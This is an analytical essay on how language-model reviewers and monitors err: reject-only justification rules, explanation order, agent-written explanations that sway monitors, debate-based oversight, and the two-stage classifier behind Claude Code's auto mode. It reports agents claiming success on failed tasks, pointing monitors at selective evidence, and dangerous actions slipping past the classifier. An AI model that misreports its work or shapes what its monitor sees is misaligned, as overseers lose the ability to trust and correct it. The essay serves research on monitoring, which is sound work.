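The second set of results for Full is more of a problem. Jin and Chen report it as the baseline for a later experiment, and it differs from the main set, presumably because they ran the prompt again. Gemini's false rejection rates under Full were 34.1%, 39.6% and 32.5% in the main results but 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% in the second. With the second figures, Gemini rejected fewer correct programs under Full than with reasons either way on two of the three sets of tasks, and its apparent strictness largely disappears. Claude's rate on HumanEval goes from 36.0% to 46.0%, which turns a negligible rise into a large one.

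GPT-4o and Mistral became clearly stricter in both sets of figures, by 12 to 30 points, although the second set lists a slightly newer Mistral model. Claude also became stricter in both, but less evenly. Llama moved in the opposite direction, becoming less likely to reject correct code in both. The finding therefore holds for three of the five models, and the fifth may not have changed.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, Jin and Chen's (2025) *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, adds some support. It used the same three sets of tasks and the same kinds of prompt on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. False rejections were more common under Full than under reasons either way in all nine combinations of model and task set, though the smallest increase was only 2.5 points. The study used only correct programs,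 so it couldn't measure false approvals. The false rejection rates also differed a good deal between the two papers, which makes the direction of the change more reliable than its size. With no reasons required, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of HumanEval's correct programs in the earlier paper and 26.2% in the later one.

### What else changed with the prompt

The request for a fix is the most obvious alternative explanation for the strictness. Asking someone to correct a program suggests that it needs correcting, and Jin and Chen attribute the strictness to explanations and repairs together, under the name "over-correction". To separate the two effects, they would have needed one prompt that asked for reasons only after a rejection and never mentioned a fix, and another that asked for a fix after a rejection and for reasons whatever the verdict.

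They also had no prompt that required reasons only for approvals, which would be a valuable comparison. If such a prompt made models more lenient by about as much as the reject-only prompt made them stricter, models would probably be leaning towards whichever verdict the prompt emphasizes. If both one-sided prompts made models stricter, the cause would have to be something else about the prompts.

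The Full prompt also differed in smaller ways. It told the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which should have prevented some false rejections, and to be specific about lines and conditions. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt can change how a reviewer interprets its task, and that using several wordings of each prompt would have made the test stronger.

Under all three prompts, the model gave its verdict before any explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. But the model had already processed the whole prompt, including the requirement to give reasons and a fix with a NO. That requirement could affect the verdict only through the model anticipating the extra output or through the prompt's framing of the task, unless the model first worked through the code in hidden reasoning.

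The search for something to cite, one of the four proposed mechanisms, is less likely here because a model that answers YES or NO at once can't write out such a search first. The signal in the wording fits better, since two of the three steps in Full apply only after a NO, and a model could easily take that as a hint that NO is the usual answer. Most of these models don't seem to have taken the wording to mean that approval was normal, though they could have.

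### Writing the reasons before the verdict

Researchers have separately studied the order of verdict and reasons. An early example, *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), found that models asked to rate dialogues gave different scores depending on whether the reasons or the score came first.

The most informative test since then comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Several of the models were much newer than those in the Sydney experiment. Most of the faults were real mistakes by code-writing models. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason, whatever the verdict.

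Most of the reviewers were again too ready to reject. Eleven of the 12 approved at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, while false rejections ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. But models that review code aren't always this strict. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct modules and approved 3.5% of faulty ones, which gives a d' of about 3.9 and a c close to 0.

Mahmud then changed two things independently, the order of the verdict and the reason, and whether the model had to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. The results for GPT-4.1 were:

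| What the model wrote | False rejections | False approvals | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then a short reason | 58.8% | 1.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Verdict, then a step-by-step trace | 61.4% | 3.5% | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Short reason, then the verdict | 33.3% | 10.5% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Step-by-step trace, then the verdict | 19.3% | 8.8% | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Writing a trace after the verdict tripled the length of the answer and didn't help, as expected if the verdict is already settled by then. Putting a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points, but the conversion suggests that GPT-4.1 became more lenient, not better at telling faulty modules from sound ones. GPT-4.1 mini followed the same pattern. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, became more sensitive. Its d' rose from 2.1 to 2.6 when the short reason came first and to 2.8 with a trace. Small differences in d' mean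 little here, because each faulty module counts for almost a point and GPT-4.1 missed only two of them under the standard prompt.

The change would still be worth making in many settings. At the billing example's base rate and costs, GPT-4.1's errors would cost about 545 per 1,000 items with the standard prompt and about 253 with a trace before the verdict. A company that needs to catch nearly every fault might prefer the standard prompt, because false approvals rose from 1.8% to 8.8% with the trace.

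Reasons-first prompting made little difference to models that already reason at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false rejection rate fell from 5.3% to 3.5%, while the rate for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 14.9% to 17.5%.

The effect also seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that in a fact-checking experiment, putting the justification first changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. These changes are small, though the criterion could have shifted without a large change in accuracy. Checking a claim against evidence may need less step-by-step work than following a circuit through several clock cycles.

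In Jin and Chen's earlier study, two alternative prompts put the analysis before the verdict and did not ask for a fix. One had the model list the obligations in the description, check each against the code and then decide. The other had it describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. False rejections fell in 14 of 18 combinations of prompt, model and task set. With the comparison prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. Since the study contained no faulty programs, a model that had simply become more lenient would have produced the same improvement.

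A model told to explain only its rejections can't write its reasons before the verdict, because the verdict determines whether it has to give any. "If you reject, explain why" therefore pushes a model towards answering first, and the weaker reviewers rejected correct code most often in that format. A model that reasons privately before it answers avoids this problem, but it could also search at length for an objection because it expects to need one, which the Sydney models couldn't do. Mahmud's study is the closest there is to a replication on newer models, but it always asked for reasons with both verdicts, so it is still unknown whether reasoning models react to a reject-only rule in the same way.

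### Reasons that models invented

Requiring the models to explain their rejections didn't block unjustified ones, because the models gave bad reasons. Jin and Chen took 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs and sorted them by main complaint. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed a logic error, usually in broad terms and often without an example of an input that would trigger it. In another 14.1%, the model held the program to a requirement that wasn't in the description. Mistaken claims about boundary conditions, such as that the code used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the description made up 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

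These figures combine the two prompts that asked for reasons, so they don't show whether Full led models to invent more requirements than the symmetric prompt did. But they are evidence against the idea that a model drops a rejection when it can't name a fault, because the models could always make a vague claim about the logic, and that was enough for them to reject the code.

Other researchers found similar complaints. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 19% of the model's false rejections to misread code, and others to missing context or demands unrelated to correctness. In a few cases the model was right to reject the code and the tests used to define correctness were wrong, which may also be true of some of the Sydney rejections. Mahmud's reviewers misapplied Verilog rules, invented timing requirements and objected to legal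 syntax.

Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the two and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews. In 93% of these, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation supported. Gemini's reviews had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of these, Gemini approved a program despite describing a fault in it. But contradictions were too rare to account for the strictness. Under Full, GPT-4o rejected about 595 correct programs, while only 39 of its explanations across all programs were contradictory or unclear.

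Committing to a verdict first makes such contradictions possible. In 15 of Mahmud's cases, a model gave its verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called one module correct and then explained that it computed XOR when the specification required XNOR. Models judged all 15 cases correctly when they gave the reason first. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, report the same behaviour on up to 5.5% of pairs in models that choose the better of two responses. An explanation can also contradict its own evidence. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a small reviewer that rejected a patch because "relevant tests failed", while citing a record that they had passed. The reviewer made this kind of mistake in 10 of its 61 false rejections, and two larger reviewers never made it.

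A reviewer can correctly reject a program but give the wrong reason. When the Sydney models rejected a faulty program, their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as incorrect output, at least 91% of the time, but matched the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. One function was supposed to count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reached 0, but it stopped at 12. The reviewer correctly identified that the count would be wrong but attributed the error to missing logic, when the programmer had used the wrong value.

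Stronger models explain their rejections more accurately. In Mahmud's audit, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect, including all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Of all the faulty modules, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Its 74% rejection rate therefore overstates how well it found faults, and the same is likely true of any reviewer that rejects most of what it sees.

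Jin and Chen suggest asking the reviewer to identify the exact part of the description that the program violates and a specific input for which it gives the wrong output, rather than just give a reason. They didn't test this, but it should raise d' as well as c, because a reviewer can usually construct such an input for a real fault and never for an imaginary one.

### Running the proposed fix

What they did test was a way to use the fixes that Full produced. When a model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description. What happened next depended on the results:

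- If both versions passed and behaved the same, the fix had changed nothing that mattered, and the rejection became an approval.
- If the original passed and the fix failed, the model had broken a working program, and the rejection again became an approval.
- If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, the system went back to the benchmark's tests alone and let the model reconsider up to twice. The rejection stood if that settled nothing.

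The averages for the five models under Full were as follows.

| Tasks | False rejections before | After | False approvals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Lowering the models' strictness alone would have let through many more faults. Claude's results on MBPP correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d') from 1.3 to 2.2, while response bias (c) moved from −0.95 to −0.49. Running the code gave the system evidence that the model didn't have when it only read the program.

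The filter appears to increase false approvals slightly, by an average of 0.9 points, but this estimate is uncertain. The filter can only turn rejections into approvals, so it can't reduce false approvals, yet Gemini's fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval. Some other difference between the runs must have caused that 1.4-point drop, which is larger than the average increase. Jin and Chen expect false approvals to increase most where the tests are thin, as they are in QuixBugs.

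A more serious limit is that the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key. A developer with tests that good could run them on the original program and would hardly need a reviewer's opinion. Code review matters most when the tests are incomplete, and the filter would then have to rely mostly on model-written tests.

Reviewers who can run code don't necessarily set the right threshold either. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The prompt allowed rejection only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and complaints about style, speed or security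 were to be treated as feedback.

Across three levels of effort, the reviewers approved 290 of 495 wrong patches (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). That gives a d' of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8, which is far more lenient than anything in the Sydney experiment. More effort helped. Opus, the largest model, approved 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort.

Limiting the grounds for rejection may have contributed to this leniency, since it rules out most invented complaints and some real ones. But Shen and colleagues used a single prompt throughout, and the wrong patches they chose had already passed one set of tests. They also judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the apparent false approvals may have been right.

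## Explanations written by the system under review

A developer can make the agent justify its work instead of making the monitor justify its verdicts. Hay and Spier's inequality seems to favour this arrangement, because an agent that has just rewritten a billing module can easily describe what it did, while a monitor would have to work it out from the code. But their model assumes that whoever carries the burden of proof produces conclusive evidence, and an agent's explanation is not conclusive, since the agent can often write one for a faulty change as easily as for a sound one.

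Two experiments from 2026 tested how such explanations affect a monitor by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the explanations that came with them. The judges in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment became stricter, while the judges in the other experiment, who assessed answers about pictures, became more lenient. Neither experiment required the monitor to justify one verdict but not the other, so the results are relevant to who should carry the burden of justification but do not directly test the reject-only rule.

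### Long accounts of checking

Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The assistant recommends either Le Sel, which meets all three requirements, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The monitor also sees seven review excerpts, including one in which a diner complains about an $80 meal at Chateau West. Every faulty recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and the review that revealed the fault was always on the screen.

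The monitor saw the recommendation with no account of how the assistant had reached it, with a four-step summary, with a longer walk-through in which the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement, or with the same walk-through plus one more claim. For faulty recommendations, the assistant falsely stated in that extra claim that it had re-examined the requirement the restaurant failed. The accounts came from a template, so they included assertions that the restaurant met each requirement but no supporting details. Five models gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

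The false claims very rarely fooled the models, which caught at least 99.3% of the faulty recommendations whichever account they saw. In 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant actually failed. The rise in false rejections from 39% to 60% came when the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described. This rise is a safer measure of the added strictness than the fall in c, because more than half of that fall comes from the catch rate rising from 98.6% to 100%, where the correction for extreme rates largely determines the result. The extra false rejections alone would lower c by only about 0.27.

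Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds. Without the names, about 60% of the false rejections included the accurate objection that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. That objection disappeared once the names were added, but longer explanations still led three of the models to reject correct recommendations more often.

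| Correct recommendations rejected | No names, no account | No names, longest account | Names, no account | Names, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without names, the false rejection rates of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. With 19 tasks, increases this small could be due to chance.

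About half of the remaining false rejections came from models treating "not proven" as "wrong", which in effect put the burden of proof on the assistant. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong and an instruction to verify claims against the evidence. Whenever the assistant says it checked something, a monitor that requires proof also has one more claim to confirm, and a handful of reviews won't confirm them all. With names on the reviews, Qwen made about 3 false rejections of this kind when it saw no account and about 15 when it saw the longest one. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because the longest account caused no more false rejections overall than the slightly shorter one.

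The extra strictness had almost no benefit. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half the recommendations are faulty, a detailed account is worth showing only when a false approval does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 10% are faulty, as in the billing example, the threshold is about 135 times.

### Explanations that support an answer

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, introduced a benchmark called JUPE. Each of 14 models saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The pictures were medical images, charts, and images in which models tend to "see" things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the answers and the explanations supporting them. For example, the explanation for the answer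 "Ethiopia" to a question about a chart of national incomes might be that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it.

Cai and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so a fall in their published value of c means a shift towards approval. The table gives c with the sign restored, and both d' and c are calculated from the average rates.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
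|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Generic text about careful analysis | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.6 | −0.38 |

A plausible explanation made the judges more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. One would expect this if the judges gave credit just for having an explanation, since wrong answers came with explanations as often as right ones. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing generic text.

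Cai and colleagues had the arguments rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to experts. On average, these worked no better than a plain justification, and the techniques that produced more rhetoric didn't mislead the judges more. Filtering manipulative language out of an agent's explanations would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

Persuasive arguments misled judges even on questions they could usually answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, the arguments cut their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

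This leniency isn't always harmful. At a base rate of 10%, plain justifications would lead the average judge to approve about 13 more wrong answers per 1,000 and reject about 96 fewer right ones. Total harm would rise only if a false approval did more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a false rejection. At the billing example's ratio of nine to one, it would rise by 2% to 3%. With a d' of about 0.5, these judges were poor monitors with or without explanations.

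### Why the results point in opposite directions

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because Gemma 3 27B was a judge in both experiments, and its rejection rate for correct answers rose in one and fell in the other. In the restaurant experiment without names on the reviews, the rate rose from 37% to 58% and its c fell by 0.68. In the picture experiment, a plain justification lowered the rate from 33% to 18% and raised its c by 0.39.

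The effect of an explanation varies by model. In JUPE, the eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw a plausible explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them slightly more often. On a separate set of pictures, though, a plain justification cut Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers from 75% to 71%.

A more promising explanation is that the monitors had different evidence. The restaurant judges could read a sentence that disproved the faulty recommendation. The picture judges had to find the disproof in an image, which they did badly, so they had more reason to rely on someone else's account of it. Justifications also had a larger effect when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges. By the same calculation as in the table, a plain justification raised c by about 0.61 with blank images, compared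 with 0.48 when the same judges could see the picture.

This also happens when the evidence isn't visual. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge trivia answers with and without the reasoning of the model that produced them. The judges were given nothing that could settle the question, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The table converts some of the results.

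| Judge | Author of the reasoning | Wrong answers approved: without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% | 2.6 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% | 2.5 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 1.5 |

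Claude became much stricter when it read the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and more lenient when it read DeepSeek's. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks sound even when the answer is wrong. A weaker model's reasoning can reveal its mistakes. In one example, the reasoning mentioned 1957, the correct year for Toyota's arrival in the United States, before settling on 1958. Unlike the explanations in JUPE, DeepSeek's reasoning also removed most of the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

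The content of the explanations differed too. Chen and colleagues' accounts contained claims that the assistant had checked each requirement, but nothing that would help a monitor decide whether it had. The plausible explanations in JUPE described what the picture supposedly showed. The restaurant accounts most closely resemble JUPE's generic text, which included a mention of careful analysis but no specifics, and which moved the judges slightly towards rejection. Reasoning about a different question moved all 14 judges towards rejection. Similarly, when Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as the boiling point of water, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%.

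These results suggest that a monitor approves more readily when an explanation supplies details that fit the answer, and less readily when it can't connect the explanation to the evidence. This accounts for more of the findings than the type of evidence or the choice of models alone. However, it relies on comparing experiments that also used different prompts, and the shift from generic text was small. Chen and colleagues suggest burying the disproof among other material as the next test. If the same accounts of checking then made monitors lenient, the visibility of the disproof would matter more than the content of the explanation.

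### Remedies

Chen and colleagues tested only one remedy, putting names on the reviews. They also propose shortening the account, removing or summarising it before the monitor sees it, and having one model check the account while another judges the work. Sending uncertain rejections to a person would help with only some models. Gemma's average confidence was 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's averages were about 94 and 95, so its confidence was not useful for identifying wrong rejections.

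Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the judges' instructions. The table shows averages for ten judges that read persuasive arguments, again with d' and c calculated from the rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Explanation, ordinary instructions | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
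| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.5 | 0.94 |

On average, telling judges to be conservative undid about a third of the shift, warning them about bias did almost nothing, and no instruction made them noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effects varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction nearly doubled Gemma 3 12B's rejections of wrong answers, from 26% to 49%, but also raised its rejections of right ones from 10% to 25%. The same instruction had no useful effect on InternVL3.5-8B.

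Having judges determine their own answer first may deserve a better test, because the prompt allowed them to output only a letter. They couldn't write an answer down before reading the argument against it. A developer could have the monitor record a verdict first, then show it the explanation in a separate step.

Withholding the explanation eliminated the shift, and a developer can do this without finding the right wording for each model. Claude Code's automated permission check, for instance, hides the agent's text from the classifier. If the monitor needs the explanation, it seems better to keep it separate from the answer. When Cai and colleagues combined the answer and explanation into one response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when they were separate.

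### Requiring an agent to argue for approval

Researchers who study how people might supervise more capable AI systems have tested a similar arrangement called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 87% of the time when an AI adviser argued for a wrong answer and 74% when it argued for a right one. Those rates give a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.2, so the judges leaned slightly towards disbelief, probably because the AI advisers of the time were bad at defending wrong answers.

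That protection weakens as advisers improve. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe in *Confirmation bias* (2025) how judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result. The human judges' most common mistake in that study was failing to get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. An agent arguing for its own approval has the same control over what the monitor learns.

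A developer could have another model argue against approval. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared a debate between two opposing sides with a single adviser, using Claude Opus 4.5 to make the arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but stayed at about 50% after they questioned the adviser. Debate did not help model judges consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

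An opponent seems to help judges most when the adviser is wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the adviser chose which answer to defend, and weak judges caught its wrong choices much more often when an opponent replied. Recchia and colleagues had people decide whether to trust a model that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The participants may have become more sceptical without becoming better at judging.

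A record of what the agent did is more useful than an argument that it did well. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks make this difficult. Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for verification. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 3% to 48% of the customer-service tasks they had failed, depending on the type of task. It also found that LLM judges were bad at noticing these false claims. With the same amount of human review, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge.

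*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much a record of an agent's steps can help a monitor. Mohammadi planted faults in an agent's work at a simulated support desk, including four types that left its final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching faultless runs equally often, so its d' was 0. No monitor could do better from the request and reply alone, because they were identical in the faulty and faultless runs. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. Faults in real work will be harder to spot than ones planted in a scripted test.

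The agent shouldn't choose which evidence the monitor sees, even if all of it is genuine. On a set of pictures of everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues' judges rejected 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, 58% of those with a plain justification, and 50% of those with a justification and a red box marking the object that the answer named. The box marked that object correctly but didn't show that the question was about it. A coding agent could mislead a monitor in the same way by pointing only to the three tests its change passes.

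Asking a second model whether the explanation is correct isn't enough either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations and barely distinguished those that would help the person get approval from those that wouldn't. One judge did far better when asked the narrower question of whether changing exactly the facts named would reverse the denial. Under the equal-width assumption, its results correspond to a d' of about 2.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the question about correctness.

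For the billing software, the agent should therefore have to say what it changed and which requirement each change meets. A separate tool should run the tests and pass the results to the monitor, each labelled with the change it concerns. The monitor can reject a change if the record is missing, which puts the burden of proof on the agent without rewarding it for eloquence. The drawback is that the monitor will also reject sound changes with poor records, much as judges in JUPE rejected more than half of the right answers that came with the wrong reasoning.

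The developer should also remeasure the monitor's error rates whenever the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be assumed to hold for another. Claude's verdicts on Qwen's and DeepSeek's reasoning are an extreme case. A developer who had tested Claude on Qwen's answers would expect it to approve 8% of the wrong ones, but after a switch to DeepSeek, Claude would approve 63%.

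## Claude Code's permission checks, human and automated

Claude Code needs permission before it runs most shell commands. Permission comes from either the user, at a prompt, or a classifier that decides in the user's place. The classifier has to reason before it finally blocks an action but can allow one without reasoning, which is close to a reject-only rule. Anthropic has measured the classifier's errors and compared its catch rate with that of people answering permission prompts.

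### How the classifier decides

Anthropic released the automated check, called auto mode, in late March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows anything that only reads files, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It works in two stages:

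- A fast filter outputs a single token, yes or no to blocking. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs.
- A reasoning stage handles only what the filter flagged. It gets the same prompt with a different final instruction, reasons step by step, and then decides whether to block.

An action that the filter clears therefore runs without any reasoning about it. But when there is reasoning, it comes before the final verdict, unlike with the reject-only prompt for code review.

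The burden of proof shifts partway through the prompt. The classifier first checks the action against more than twenty rules, covering actions such as mass deletion and disabling logs. If a rule matches, the classifier should treat the action as unauthorised unless an exception applies or the user's own words cover it. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current version also blocks an action when the check returns no verdict, which is the opposite of the default for patent examiners.

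### Why a second look at rejections can only add leniency

The reasoning stage examines only the actions that the filter flags, and the classifier blocks an action only if both stages reject it. Adding the reasoning stage can therefore lower the hit rate H for dangerous actions and the false-rejection rate F for sound ones, but it can't raise either. Because a fall in either rate raises c, the criterion can only become more lenient or stay the same.

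This holds for any review that considers only rejections, however well the reasoning stage works. The effect on sensitivity depends on how much more often the reasoning stage overturns mistaken blocks than correct ones. Reviewing only approvals would shift the criterion the other way and could only make a monitor stricter.

The proof compares the full classifier with the filter alone, so it doesn't show that the classifier is more lenient than a single-stage design would have been. Anthropic could make the filter strict because the reasoning stage would correct it, as with the radiologists' two readings. A filter that had to decide alone would presumably have different instructions.

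### What the reasoning stage changed

Anthropic measured false rejections on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false approvals on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. The table combines the false-rejection rate with each of the two false-approval rates.

| | Dangerous actions approved | Sound actions rejected | d' | c |
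|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions, filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Real actions, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic actions, filter alone | 1.8% | 8.5% | 3.5 | −0.36 |
| Synthetic actions, both stages | 5.7% | 0.4% | 4.2 | 0.54 |

On the real actions, the reasoning stage overturned about 95% of the filter's mistaken blocks and 11% of its correct ones. These reversals necessarily made the criterion much more lenient, and d' also rose.

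The evidence for increased leniency is stronger than the evidence for increased sensitivity. If the bell curve for dangerous actions were about 2.3 times as wide as the one for sound actions, moving one threshold would produce both pairs of rates for the real actions, with no change in the ability to tell them apart. The sample also contains only 52 dangerous actions, so the 17% rate represents 9 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were either denied or flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous actions that were too subtle for anyone to notice.

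The figures don't show that reasoning itself caused the leniency. The reasoning stage's final instruction adds a request for careful thought and drops the request to err towards blocking, and either change could have let more actions through.

Reasoning about approvals could have prevented at most 6.6 points of the 17% false-approval rate. The filter missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions, and the reasoning stage released about another 10.4% that the filter had caught. The reasoning stage would still have released that 10.4% if it had examined every action.

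Anthropic's account of the misses fits this. In most of those it examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something else for the user's consent. For instance, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. Reasoning may have allowed the classifier to rationalise the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

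The classifier's errors also depended on what it read. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages so they can't influence the decision. When Anthropic included them along with tool outputs, the classifier performed worse on the real dangerous actions. A version that read only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, had the fewest false approvals, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

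### Whether the trade is worth it

Anthropic doesn't report the base rate of dangerous actions, but if it were one in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 actions that reach the classifier would be dangerous.

| Per 100,000 actions | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions rejected | 8,492 | 400 |
| Dangerous actions approved | 7 | 17 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 1% | 17% |

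The reasoning stage avoids about 8,090 false rejections and adds about 10 false approvals. It is worthwhile unless a false approval is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false rejection. That threshold depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous actions, falling to about 77 if one action in 100 is dangerous and rising to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is. With the original base rate and the error rates for synthetic actions, the threshold is about 2,100.

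The ratio of 780 is less serious than it sounds, because a false rejection here does very little harm. Claude Code tells the agent that its action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way. If that wastes a minute, 780 false rejections waste 13 hours. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes attempted migrations against a production database, and a successful one could easily do more harm than the loss of 13 hours. If we count only retries, the filter alone might be the better choice for work on important systems.

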